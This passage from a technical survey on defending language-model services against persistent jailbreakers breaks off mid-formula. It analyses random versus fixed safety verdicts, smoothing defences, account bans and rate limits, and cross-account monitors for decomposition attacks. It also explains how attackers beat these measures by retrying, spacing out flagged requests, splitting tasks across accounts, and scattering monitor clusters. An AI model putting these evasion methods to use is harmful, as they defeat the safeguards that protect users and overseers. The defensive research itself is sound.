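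Their experiments show that over-optimisation is a real danger with a weak reward model but may never appear with a good one. They had the small model Phi-3-Mini answer school mathematics problems and used each of four reward models to select from 8,192 answers per problem. Selecting with the smallest reward model left accuracy 5.6% lower than drawing a single answer, while selecting with the largest raised it by 13%. An alternative selection method that avoids favouring extreme scores turned the loss into a gain of about 1%, though it made no clear difference with the better reward models.

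Drawing more answers can make a system with a safety filter less safe. Many systems discard the candidates that the filter rejects and release the one that scores highest for helpfulness among the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) study what happens to the unsafe answers that the filter misses in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. If these answers tend to score higher for helpfulness than the safe ones, the ranking will favor them. That is plausible for a harmful request, because an answer that complies can look more helpful than one that declines. In the worst case, the unsafe share of released answers approaches 100% as n grows, however rarely the filter makes a mistake. The 16% limit in the worked example holds only if the service releases the first candidate that passes the filter.

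To measure the effect, Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They filtered the answers with a larger version of Llama Guard and ranked the rest with one of two reward models, Beaver or Skywork. They then used another classifier to label the released answers as safe or unsafe. With one candidate per prompt, 9.1% of released answers were unsafe. With 256, the share rose to 13.4% using Beaver but fell to 6.8% using Skywork.

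The candidates and the filter were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the ranking. At 256 candidates, at least one safe answer passed the filter in all but 1.6% of cases. In 11.7% of cases, Beaver ranked an unsafe answer first even though a safe one was available, which accounted for nearly all its other failures. The figure for Skywork was 5.3%. These percentages exclude refusals. The service also refuses less often with more candidates, so the total number of unsafe answers would rise faster under Beaver than the percentages suggest, and it might also rise under Skywork.

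One remedy is to stop maximising the safety score. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) argues that the score only has to clear a threshold, and that pushing it higher can make answers too cautious to be useful. Its method, SafeThink, applies such a threshold to a model's reasoning as the model writes it. With a threshold, selection also no longer favours answers that the judge overrates, but unsafe answers that clear the threshold still get through.

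Wachi and colleagues tested a compromise that favours high-scoring answers but limits how strongly it does so. They proved that the unsafe share stays within a limit that doesn't depend on n, the number of answers drawn. This protects against a bad ranking, but the compromise does worse than taking the top score when the ranking is good. With Skywork scoring the answers, the compromise released unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the top score.

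A defender therefore has to know how reliable its judge is on the answers with the highest scores, and measuring this takes many human ratings. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful and gets a top score, there is more than a one-in-three chance that a sample of 1,000 human-rated answers will include no such answer.

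## Should safety decisions be fixed or random?

A screening step can decide at random, so its verdict may change when someone resends the same text, or it can always give the same text the same verdict. Random verdicts give an attacker another chance each time they resend a text, and fixed verdicts prevent this at that step.

But an attacker can also change the text. If verdicts are fixed, an attacker who finds a wording that passes can reuse or sell it and expect it to keep working. Random verdicts make that wording less reliable. They also make it harder for the attacker to tell whether a change to the request helped or the attempt was just lucky.

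### Repeating a request until the verdict changes

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls the weakness of random verdicts the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. The paper compares random defences for image classifiers with versions that make their random choices once and keep them. Both versions are right equally often on average on a single attempt, but only the random version does worse as the attacker repeats the same input.

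One test of this used randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. Using more copies made the result more consistent. But even with 100 copies per vote, the number used in the original defence, the random version began to do worse than the fixed one as the attacker kept submitting the same image.

Making the verdict fixed rather than random does not help block an attacker's first attempt, though. The defence will classify some harmful inputs as safe, and it will let those through every time.

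### What happened when Zhang and colleagues removed the randomness

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in four open language models. They disguised each of 100 harmful goals as computer code and sent each disguised request 100 times, first with the model's temperature at 1 and then at 0. The text of each request stayed the same, so repetition could only help through randomness in the system.

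The defences differ in which model judges safety and when. SAGE, a self-check defence, adds an instruction telling the protected model to examine the request for harm and then refuse or answer, all in one response. LLM Self Defense uses a second call to the same model to judge the answer it has just written. SelfDefend checks the request with a separate model that always runs at temperature 0. Llama Guard 3 also screens the request separately. The table gives the number of goals, out of 100, that the attack achieved at least once, at temperature 1 and then at temperature 0.

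| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 → 83 | 97 → 74 | 98 → 86 | 95 → 81 |
| SAGE | 59 → 16 | 12 → 0 | 17 → 1 | 25 → 14 |
| LLM Self Defense | 88 → 43 | 58 → 31 | 97 → 77 | not tested |
| SelfDefend | 21 → 13 | 21 → 17 | 20 → 16 | 18 → 15 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9 → 6 | 10 → 9 | 9 → 7 | not tested |

The undefended models are the control, since their answers also become less random at temperature 0. On Llama-3.1-8B, the change cut the goals lost under SAGE by 73% and those lost with no defence by 14%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference of 59 percentage points mainly to the self-check's own verdict. The difference was 76 points on Gemma, 82 on Qwen and 29 on the larger Llama. For SelfDefend, it was 25 points on Llama-3.1-8B, −5 on Gemma, 8 on Qwen and 2 on the larger Llama.

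SelfDefend's judge ran at temperature 0 throughout, so changing the protected model's temperature could not have changed the judge's verdict. A sceptic could therefore say that the experiment's result is true by definition. Zhang and colleagues reply that their finding is the size of the effect. The extra fall under SAGE was 1.9 to 6.8 times the fall in the undefended control, although nothing in the design of a self-check implies that it should be more sensitive to randomness than the model it protects.

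The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction. Temperature also affects how readily a model complies, and the control removes only part of that influence. On the 70B model, the 27-point gap between SAGE and SelfDefend has a 95% interval from −7 to 60, so it could be due to chance. SelfDefend's 25-point difference on Llama-3.1-8B shows that a system with a fixed judge can still be sensitive to temperature. Llama Guard's counts are too small for a good estimate of the effect's size.

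The experiment also favors fixed verdicts because the attacker never reworded anything. In the test on Llama-3.1-8B, rewording the disguised request let the attacker achieve 44 more goals against Llama Guard, but raised the total against SAGE only from 67 to 74, a difference that could be noise. (SAGE's 67 differs from the 59 in the table because the tests used slightly different versions of the disguise.) Unlike Llama Guard, SAGE failed when the attacker repeated the same disguised request enough times.

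LLM Self Defense was less sensitive to temperature than SAGE on all three models, although both have the protected model make the safety decision. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute SAGE's greater sensitivity to screening and answering in one response, which samples the safety decision again with every answer. They advise developers to make the safety decision deterministically in a separate call. They didn't measure how much delay and computation this adds or how many harmless requests it wrongly refuses.

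A fix that takes less compute would be to keep the single response but require the model to state a verdict before it answers. This weakened SAGE on all four models, although Zhang and colleagues had expected it to help. The number of goals lost rose from 22 to 86 on Qwen and from 8 to 37 on Gemma. The published instruction apparently works best when the model is free to choose how it reasons toward a refusal.

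A separate judge is also easier to evaluate. SelfDefend blocked between 81% and 82% of the disguised requests regardless of which of three models it protected, while LLM Self Defense, a self-check, blocked between 19% and 74%. A company that changes its main model every few months would have to retest a self-check each time.

### Blocking attempts and protecting goals

On Gemma, the self-check defence SAGE stopped 99.8% of attempts and the classifier Llama Guard stopped 95.6%, yet attackers reached 12 goals against SAGE and 10 against Llama Guard. About 23 of every 10,000 attempts succeeded against SAGE, compared with 444 against Llama Guard. That is an average of about 2 successful attempts per goal reached against SAGE and 44 against Llama Guard.

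Llama Guard usually gave the same verdict on the same text, so the few requests it passed reached the model almost every time. The model then complied about half the time, much as it did with no defence. SAGE made a new decision on each attempt, so its rare failures were spread across more goals. In principle, 100 successes in 10,000 attempts could all be on one goal, or they could be on 100 different goals.

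More repeats of the same text would probably hurt SAGE more than the classifier. If a goal gets past SAGE once in 500 attempts, SAGE will usually block the first 100 but fail later, whereas a text that the classifier blocks every time will stay blocked. However, the counts vary between runs. In an earlier round, repeating the test on Gemma changed the number of goals that SAGE failed to block from 15 to 8.

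### Altering copies of a request and voting

Some defences use randomness on purpose. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) addresses attacks that append an optimised string of near-gibberish to a request. The researchers found that randomly changing 10% of the characters in these strings could cut the attack's success below 1%. SmoothLLM therefore makes several copies of each request, randomly changes some characters in each, and gets an answer to every copy. A judge labels the answers, and the service releases one with the majority label.

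The defence worked very well against GCG, the best-known attack of this kind. Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on the open model Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. With more than six copies and randomly replaced characters, both figures fell below 1%. The defence was less effective against PAIR, which rewrites the request in ordinary language and so doesn't depend on exact characters. It cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 by only about half.

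Robey and colleagues point out that GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce one string, while SmoothLLM typically needs at most 20 per request. This comparison makes the defence look more efficient than it is, because an attacker can reuse the string, but the service must process the extra copies for every request from every user. Garbled requests also get worse answers. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a common-sense reasoning test fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

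SmoothLLM comes with a mathematical guarantee, which assumes that an attack always fails once k or more characters of its string have changed. From the length of the string, one can then calculate α, the chance that a randomly altered copy is harmless. With n copies, the chance that the vote comes out safe is

Σ C(n, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(n−t), for t from n/2 (rounded up) to n,

where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of n. Real strings don't fail so neatly, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic certificate for the same defence.

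The guarantee covers only one request, and an attacker who retries has a higher chance of success. Suppose a service makes ten newly altered copies of the request on each attempt and releases a harmful answer only if at least six copies produce one. If each copy has a 10% chance of working for the attacker, the vote fails about 0.015% of the time, and the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is 1.5%. If each copy has a 30% chance, the vote fails 4.7% of the time, and the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is 99%.

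In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), Ji, Hou and colleagues replaced the random characters with changes that preserve meaning. Their defence, SemanticSmooth, can correct a request's spelling, change its tense, swap in synonyms, or translate, summarise, paraphrase or reformat it. A small trained model chooses which changes to apply. Summarising, for instance, may remove a fictional story that an attacker has wrapped around a request. The service again takes a vote over the answers. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) notes that using a second model to paraphrase or judge adds a lot of computation, and that the second model may need defending too.

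Zhang and colleagues tested a version that votes over five paraphrases, using the same disguised requests. It cut the per-attempt success rate from 50% to 33% on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen, but the number of goals reached in 100 attempts fell only from 95 to 93 on Llama and from 96 to 92 on Qwen. A test with one attempt per goal would show the defence stopping about a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but an attacker with 100 attempts would reach nearly as many goals as without the defence.

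This is unsurprising, because for a goal with a 5% chance per attempt, cutting the chance by a third only lowers success over 100 attempts from 99.4% to 96.6%. The cut matters more for a goal that starts at 0.5%, where success falls from 39% to 28%, but few of the disguised requests were that unlikely to work. On Gemma, however, SemanticSmooth cut the per-attempt rate from 52% to under 3%, and the number of goals reached from 97 to 54. All three results may overstate how well the defence works, because its judge saw the original, undisguised request, which a real service wouldn't have.

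### Whether randomness hinders a search

The best argument for randomness is that it hinders attackers who learn from each response. Many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image most increases the classifier's error. If the defence transforms the image at random, the gradient changes each time, which makes it hard for a simple attack to follow.

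Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to get around this. The attacker averages the gradient over many random transformations t of the image x:

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))].

Here f is the classifier's output, E the average over transformations and ∇ the gradient. Following the averaged gradient leads to an image that fools the classifier under most transformations. Athalye and colleagues examined nine recent defences, seven of which depended on making gradients useless, through randomness or other means. They broke six of these seven completely and one partly. One of the broken defences, which randomly transformed each image, ended with 0% accuracy.

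These attackers had full access to the classifier, which customers of a commercial language model don't have. Randomness may work better against outsiders, who can only send queries and compare results. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) proposed it for that purpose, but noted that attackers had beaten other random defences by averaging over several queries. Lucas and colleagues also accept that randomness can hinder query-based search.

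However, randomness gave little benefit in tests against attackers with full access. Fixed versions of two image defences did about as well as the random originals. For a third, which adds noise to an image and then cleans it up, using a single fixed noise pattern lowered accuracy under attack from 88% to 67%, but alternating among three patterns restored it. This is some evidence for using a little variation, but not for making a new random choice on every query.

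Noise in a filter slows an attacker's search for jailbreaks, but averaging it out wastes unusually little effort because every measurement is also another attempt. Suppose that one wording passes a random filter 10% of the time and another 20%. To have a 95% chance of ranking them correctly, the attacker must send each about 70 times, and by then they will have got past the filter about 20 times in total. In a service with several stages, passing the filter isn't enough to succeed, so noise hinders the attacker somewhat more. Even so, a defender worried about people probing a stable boundary probably gains more by monitoring for probing than by adding noise.

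### Temperature zero, seeds and shared servers

A service can hold its safety verdict fixed while leaving the main model's answers random. Setting everything to temperature 0 would be cruder, because it preserves mistakes as well as good decisions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, attacks on four undefended models at temperature 0 still succeeded for between 74 and 86 of the 100 disguised goals, depending on the model.

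Lowering the temperature part of the way achieves less. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAGE lost 67 goals at temperature 1 and 55 at 0.5. Biroli's barrier model suggests why a moderate reduction is weak protection. Averaged over random variations of a request, the per-attempt success rate in that model is proportional to

βT / (1 + βT),

where T is the temperature and β is larger for requests on which variations typically add smaller barriers. Halving T therefore at most doubles the number of new variations the attacker needs. The formula can't hold all the way down, since it would make every attack fail at temperature 0, which the undefended models plainly contradict.

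A service that alters requests at random as a defence can fix the random seed so that the same request always produces the same altered copies. If the seed never changes, an attacker who learns it can test attacks elsewhere before sending them. The service could instead derive the seed from the request's text, the user's account and a secret key. Repeating a request from one account would then produce the same alterations, but the same request from another account would be altered differently. This would limit the resale of successful wordings, since they might fail for the buyer, but an attacker with many accounts could still try the same request against many different alterations.

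Temperature 0 and a fixed seed don't guarantee the same output on a shared server, because the batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers, and that order can change the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines found that the calculation repeats exactly if the server processes exactly the same set of requests, but a user can't see or control what other people send. This finding counters the common explanation that outputs vary because processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

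Thinking Machines' 1,000 identical requests asked about the physicist Richard Feynman, and the answers first differed on his birthplace, with 992 giving "Queens, New York" and eight "New York City". Keeping the order of additions fixed made all 1,000 answers identical but slowed the model. In a separate benchmark on a smaller model, the run took 42 seconds instead of 26, although the company had not fully optimised the code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, built on this work.

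*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the chips a model runs on can also alter its responses. The problem is worst in reasoning models, where a tiny rounding difference early on can change the rest of a long chain of thought.

A judge that reasons at length before its verdict is therefore harder to make consistent than a classifier that returns a single label. With a single label, rounding can change the result only when the two options are almost tied. Those near-ties occur on requests close to the decision boundary, where a searching attacker will spend most of their time.

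### Remembering refusals and normalising requests

A service can avoid most of these numerical problems by storing its refusals. If the same request arrives again, the service returns the stored refusal without rerunning the model. This makes a random decision permanent after the first refusal, and the method works on any hardware.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test such a memory, but their figures suggest how much it could help at most. On Llama-3.1-8B under SAGE, the disguised requests succeeded on 4.7% of individual attempts and, with retries, reached 67 of 100 goals. A perfect memory would limit the attacker to what the first attempt achieves, which is about five goals in 100.

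The memory would have to cover the model's refusals as well as the classifier's. When Zhang and colleagues put the classifier WildGuard in front of the same model and repeatedly sent the same text for each goal, 26% of attempts succeeded, but the attack reached 58 goals. Each time a text got past the classifier, the model generated a new answer.

Storing exact text stops only exact repeats, so an attacker can get around it by adding a comma. The service has to recognise a reworded request as the same one. Matching too strictly would miss the attacker's rewording, but if the service matches too loosely, it may refuse a nurse who asks about the symptoms of an overdose because someone else asked how to cause one. Remembering decisions also means that a user who is refused by mistake can no longer fix the problem by simply asking again.

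Normalisation tries to reduce different versions of a request to one standard form before the service screens it or looks it up. Zhang and colleagues used a normalisation step that converted equivalent characters to a common form, made all letters lower case and collapsed repeated spaces, but it failed to merge any typographic variants.

That undid the attack's random capitals, but not its scrambling of letters within words or its character substitutions. Removing one source of variation doesn't make any of the texts identical if another source still makes each one unique.

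Normalisation also helped the attacker slightly, because the service passed the cleaned-up text to the model, which could read it more easily. With no classifier in place, the per-attempt success rate rose from 11.3% to 15.0%, but by 100 attempts the attacker had achieved 89 goals with or without normalisation. Before deploying such a step, defenders can check with little effort whether it merges different requests into the same text, by running it on stored attack requests and counting the distinct results.

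A stronger version would correct the scrambled words or have a model restate the request plainly. But if the restatement is random, the same request will reach the classifier in a new wording each time, so an attacker gets the benefit of rewording it just by repeating it.

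## Rate limits, bans and monitoring across attempts

Except for storing refusals, the defences described so far don't take into account who sent a request or what else that person has tried. A service can also cap the number of attempts per account, ban accounts that raise too many flags, or look for an attack spread over many accounts. A flag is a record that a classifier marked a request or answer as suspicious.

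### Online and offline guessing

Websites have long used limits like these to protect passwords. When an attacker guesses online, by typing passwords into a login page, the website checks each guess, so it can refuse to accept any more. But an attacker who has stolen the website's password file can guess offline, testing passwords on their own computers as fast as the hardware allows, and the website can't stop them.

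The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets login rules for federal agencies. Its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), requires a service to disable a password after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of restoring locked accounts. An attacker with 100 guesses at a random six-digit code has a one in 10,000 chance of finding it.

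Services can't limit offline guesses this way, so the rules require them to store passwords in a scrambled form that is deliberately slow to compute, which slows each guess. NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers*, guidance for an earlier edition, adds that a password has to be considerably longer to resist offline guessing than to resist limited online guessing.

Attacking a commercial AI service is like guessing a code online, because every attempt passes through the company's servers. But a cap of 100 guesses protects a six-digit code mainly because each guess is very unlikely to be right, and many harmful goals are much easier to achieve. On the α = 0.4 curve from the earlier example, cutting the attempts per goal from 10,000 to 100 lowers success only from 96% to 74%. The same cut is far more effective when the goal is hard. If one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, it lowers the attacker's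 chance from 9.5% to 0.1%.

A rate limit without a cap on total requests only delays the attacker. At 100 attempts a day, an attack that works on 0.1% of attempts takes ten days on average to succeed. The delay is still useful if the developer detects and blocks the attack before then.

An AI service also has to count failures differently from a login system. NIST recommends resetting the count after a successful login, since the person has proved who they are. If an AI service reset its count after each harmless request, an attacker could clear it at will. A better model is the rule for codes sent to a phone, where requesting a new code doesn't reset the count. Starting a new conversation shouldn't reset it either.

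### Extra accounts, downloaded models and many victims

A per-account cap works better when it is harder to open another account. With 100 attempts per account and a per-attempt success rate of 0.1%, each account has a 9.5% chance of success, so the attacker needs about ten accounts on average. Opening that many is easy if each takes only an email address. Requiring a paid subscription or a phone number makes it harder, and an identity check that allows one account per person makes it much harder. But identity checks also exclude people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and a determined attacker may be able to buy or steal someone else's account.

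An attacker who can download a model is in the same position as the offline guesser. The developer can't count attempts, ban the user or update copies that people already have. It also can't slow down each attempt, as a website can slow down guesses at stolen passwords, because ordinary users want the model to run fast. The attacker may not need repeated attempts at all, because a downloaded model's refusal behaviour can be removed. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used such a version of the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in its experiments. Caps on attempts therefore matter most for goals that need a stronger model than the attacker can download.

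An attacker who plants a prompt injection where 10,000 people's agents will read it makes 10,000 attempts, but only one is visible in each account. At the 0.2% single-attempt success rate that Anthropic measured for Opus 5 on a fixed set of attacks, about 20 of those agents would follow the injected instructions. The actual number could easily be zero or several hundred, because similar agents tend to respond to the same text in the same way.

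Caps and bans don't help in this case because the accounts belong to the victims. The service has to notice the same suspicious text appearing across many accounts. That should be easier than spotting a careful jailbreaker, at least if the attacker doesn't vary the text. Blocking the text then protects everyone who hasn't yet encountered it.

### Why failed attempts give the attacker away

A rate limit treats every request alike, but a service can also ban an account based on its failed attempts. Someone who needs 1,000 attempts at a forbidden request will probably trigger a classifier many times before one succeeds.

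Suppose that each attempt has a chance s of succeeding and a chance f of raising a flag, that the two never happen together, and that the service bans an account at its first flag. An attempt that leads to neither changes nothing, so all that matters is which comes first:

P(success before the ban) = s / (s + f).

If s is 0.1% and f is 50%, the chance is 0.2% per account, and the attacker needs about 500 accounts for each success. If the service waits until the k-th flag, the chance becomes

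P(success before the ban) = 1 − (f / (s + f))^k.

With a ban at the tenth flag, that is about 2%, or 50 accounts per success.

The ban increases the number of accounts the attacker uses up, but the attacker still needs about 1,000 attempts on average. When success is rare, the number of accounts per success is roughly f/(s × k). At a dollar per account, a first-flag ban would add about $500 to the cost of an attack, which is not much for a valuable goal, but the same ban would stop nearly all attackers if each account required a different verified person.

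*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute in February, describes automated attacks on two deployed classifiers. The attacks took 660,000 and 800,000 queries, and each attack cost a few hundred dollars. They raised many flags, but the accounts used were exempt from bans. Query costs this low don't protect a service, but banning flagged accounts might. If only one query in 100 raised a flag and the service banned each account at its tenth flag, 660,000 queries would use up about 660 accounts.

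Bans also change which attack is best. Suppose a second attack succeeds only 0.02% of the time but raises a flag on just 1% of attempts. It needs 5,000 attempts instead of 1,000, so it looks five times worse in an ordinary test. But under a first-flag ban, it uses about 50 accounts per success instead of 500.

The formula assumes that a ban takes effect immediately. If the service reviews flags once a day and the attacker can make 1,000 attempts in that time, the chance of success before the ban is 63%, however many flags the attempts raise. The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing, but attackers keep what they learned from a banned account, so the fiftieth account may be more dangerous than the first.

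### Harmless users who raise flags

Banning users at their first flag would also ban some harmless users. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, a user who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of raising at least one flag, but only about a one in nine million chance of raising at least ten.

The table compares several thresholds for the attacker in the example above, who has a 0.1% chance of success and a 50% chance of being flagged on each attempt.

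| Ban at flag number | Attacker's chance per account | Accounts per success | Harmless users banned within 1,000 requests | Harmless users banned within 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 500 | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 170 | 8% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 50 | almost none | 54% |
| 30 | 5.8% | 17 | almost none | almost none |

If a million harmless users each sent 1,000 requests, banning at the third flag would close about 80,000 of their accounts. Banning at the tenth flag would close almost none, but the attacker would need only about a third as many accounts.

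A service shouldn't simply count flags over the life of an account, because heavy users eventually reach any fixed number, as the last column shows. A rule based on recent activity works better, such as a ban for ten flags within any 100 requests. An attacker who raises a flag on half of all attempts is banned after about 20 requests, while a harmless user with a false-flag rate of one in 1,000 essentially never is. The attacker can avoid the ban by sending 20 harmless requests for every attempt, which spreads the flags too far apart to trigger the rule. But 1,000 attempts then take 21,000 requests, so the rule still makes the attack slower and more expensive.

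However, false flags will fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse, such as security engineers and toxicologists. If a classifier flags 5% of an engineer's requests, the engineer will reach ten flags after about 200 requests. An attacker careful enough to keep their flag rate at 5% would reach ten flags after about as many. No threshold on the number of flags can separate the two, so the service needs other information, such as a human reviewer's reading of the requests or proof of the engineer's job.

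An attacker might also try to get other people banned. NIST's rules allow techniques that stop an attacker from locking someone out of their account by entering wrong passwords. AI services have a similar problem, because text planted in a web page or email can raise flags on a victim's account. A service should probably count only flags raised by what the user typed, or at least give other flags less weight.

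### Detecting a series of queries to an image classifier

Researchers studied this kind of monitoring on image classifiers before chatbots became widespread. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed a defence that stores earlier queries. It was meant to stop attackers who repeatedly change an image slightly and check whether the classifier's label changes. Each of their queries therefore closely resembles the ones before it, even if no single image looks suspicious.

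Chen and colleagues' detector converts each image to a short list of numbers, chosen so that images that look alike get similar lists. It finds the earlier queries from the same account that are most like the new one and averages their distances from it. If the average is below a threshold, the service cancels the account. Chen and colleagues measured the defence by how many accounts an attacker would lose before succeeding, as in the ban model above. They also suggested letting a random number of further queries through before the ban, so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered it, though this allows a few extra attempts per account.

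Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary images sent in random order, which is the false-flag rate in the table. At that rate, a service that banned users at the first flag would ban most of them within 1,000 images. They acknowledge that a real service might need a lower rate. Real users also don't send images in random order. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (2026) gives the example of a security camera, whose nearly identical frames could look like an attack.

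Another weakness of the 2019 detector was that it cleared its memory after each detection, because it needed a lot of computing resources to run. *Blacklight* (2020), which introduced a rival defence, reports that the older detector caught only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Blacklight cut the success rate of the best attacks of the time to as low as 0%. Another defence, SEAT, targeted attackers who query a model to train a copy of it, and forced them to create as many as 65 accounts per copy.

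These results did not hold against attackers who studied the defences. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, 2023) describes attacks that first send queries to learn how a defence behaves, then choose queries that it won't detect as related. These attacks raised success rates against recent stateful defences from almost 0% to almost 100%, within reasonable query budgets. Nasr and colleagues later found much the same pattern in defences for language models.

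A defender could instead flag accounts that send many queries near the classifier's decision boundary, where an attacker has to search, regardless of how similar the queries are. But *Enhancing Stateful Detection* points out that someone who can already send such queries is probably close to a successful attack, so the flag may come too late.

A service can't monitor the work an attacker does elsewhere. Chen and colleagues exclude attacks developed entirely on a substitute model and then sent to the real one, because these leave no series of queries to detect. An attacker can practise on a downloaded language model in the same way, so that only the final few attempts reach the service. Such attacks don't always transfer, but the ones that do avoid both caps and bans.

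### Misuse split into innocent-looking requests

Most attacks in this report repeat a request that is plainly forbidden. In a decomposition attack, the attacker instead divides a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, then combines the answers. If a classifier checks each part separately, there may be no good reason to block any of them.

If all the parts appear in one conversation, the model may recognize how they fit together. Anthropic tested this with a simulated user who asked Mythos 5 for the components of a covert influence campaign one by one, as separate technical questions. The model declined the later requests because of what the user had already assembled through the earlier ones. In tests on violent extremism, it also rejected attempts to "start fresh" mid-conversation. But a user can open a new conversation, where the model can't see the earlier requests unless the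 service supplies them.

A separate monitor can also read the whole conversation. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated AI agent transcripts, which covered decomposition attacks, prompt injections and harmless tasks. The best kind of monitor judged what the agent was doing as well as what the messages contained. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one, was 0.95 on decomposition attacks and 0.99 on prompt injections. Monitors that judged only content scored 0.52 on prompt injections, barely better than guessing.

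All the monitors were poor at timing their first flag on decomposition attacks, even though they could usually tell harmful transcripts from harmless ones. Pramod and colleagues counted a detection as useful only if the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that completed the attacker's goal. In one of their examples, at message 25 the agent commits to sending a password-stealing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would stop an agent that had done nothing wrong, and a flag at message 71 would be too late to protect the data.

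Anthropic got a similar result in a test where models write software exploits. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. A late flag can still justify a ban and help the developer block the next attack, but its effect on the damage from the current one depends on how much the agent has already done.

Attackers can also divide a task between accounts, and some have done so. In a case Anthropic disclosed in 2025, attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty targets. They kept the overall plan in a separate program, which gave the agent small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the operation afterwards by combining evidence from separate sessions.

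*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Davis Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind, built to test defences. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, planned the work and gave pieces of it to copies of the stronger GPT-5.2, none of which saw the whole task. With this help, the weaker model solved 37% to 40% of a set of hard security exercises, up from none on its own. At modest false-positive rates, a monitor that read one conversation at a time caught the attack only about 20% of the time, although it caught nearly all attacks that stayed within one conversation.

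Their defence groups related conversations from different accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the conversation to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with the centres of existing groups, which is much faster than comparing it with every past conversation. Each group keeps its most suspicious members. If a request scores high, or its group contains enough moderately suspicious material from several sessions, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse. About 99% of requests skip this last step and have almost no delay.

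Davis Brown and colleagues mixed the attacks with harmless conversations, using either 10 or 100 for each harmful one. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
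| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts, stricter | 85% | 4.3% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time, stricter | 85% | 9.0% |

Looking across accounts helps, but these false-positive rates are far too high for automatic bans. At 1.5%, a service would wrongly refuse 15,000 of every million harmless conversations. Real attacks are also much rarer than one conversation in 100, and the monitor's advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew.

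Six testers with full knowledge of how the monitor worked spent two months making more than 100,000 attacks on it from 1,159 user IDs. Davis Brown and colleagues had designed the monitor for divided tasks, but it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack when they changed accounts. A monitor that looks across accounts can link those variants, so opening more accounts doesn't fully hide a best-of-N attack. The testers also found that superficial changes of vocabulary could scatter one attack over several groups, so the final version compares each request with several nearby groups at once.

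### When the service can't tell whose answers go together

An earlier benchmark from an overlapping team, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), found that decomposition attacks could often get past a monitor that looked across separate conversations. Sun and colleagues argue that, under some conditions, no monitor could do well. For example, three accounts might each ask for a different harmless piece of code. The accounts could belong to an attacker who will combine the answers, or to three strangers. If the service sees exactly the same requests in both cases, any rule will treat both the same way, so it can stop the attacker only by also refusing the strangers.

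Sun and colleagues turn this into a limit on what any defence can achieve. They assume that attackers and harmless users ask for the same pieces in ways the service can't tell apart, and that nobody retries. Attack success on the least protected task is then at least

1 − B/D,

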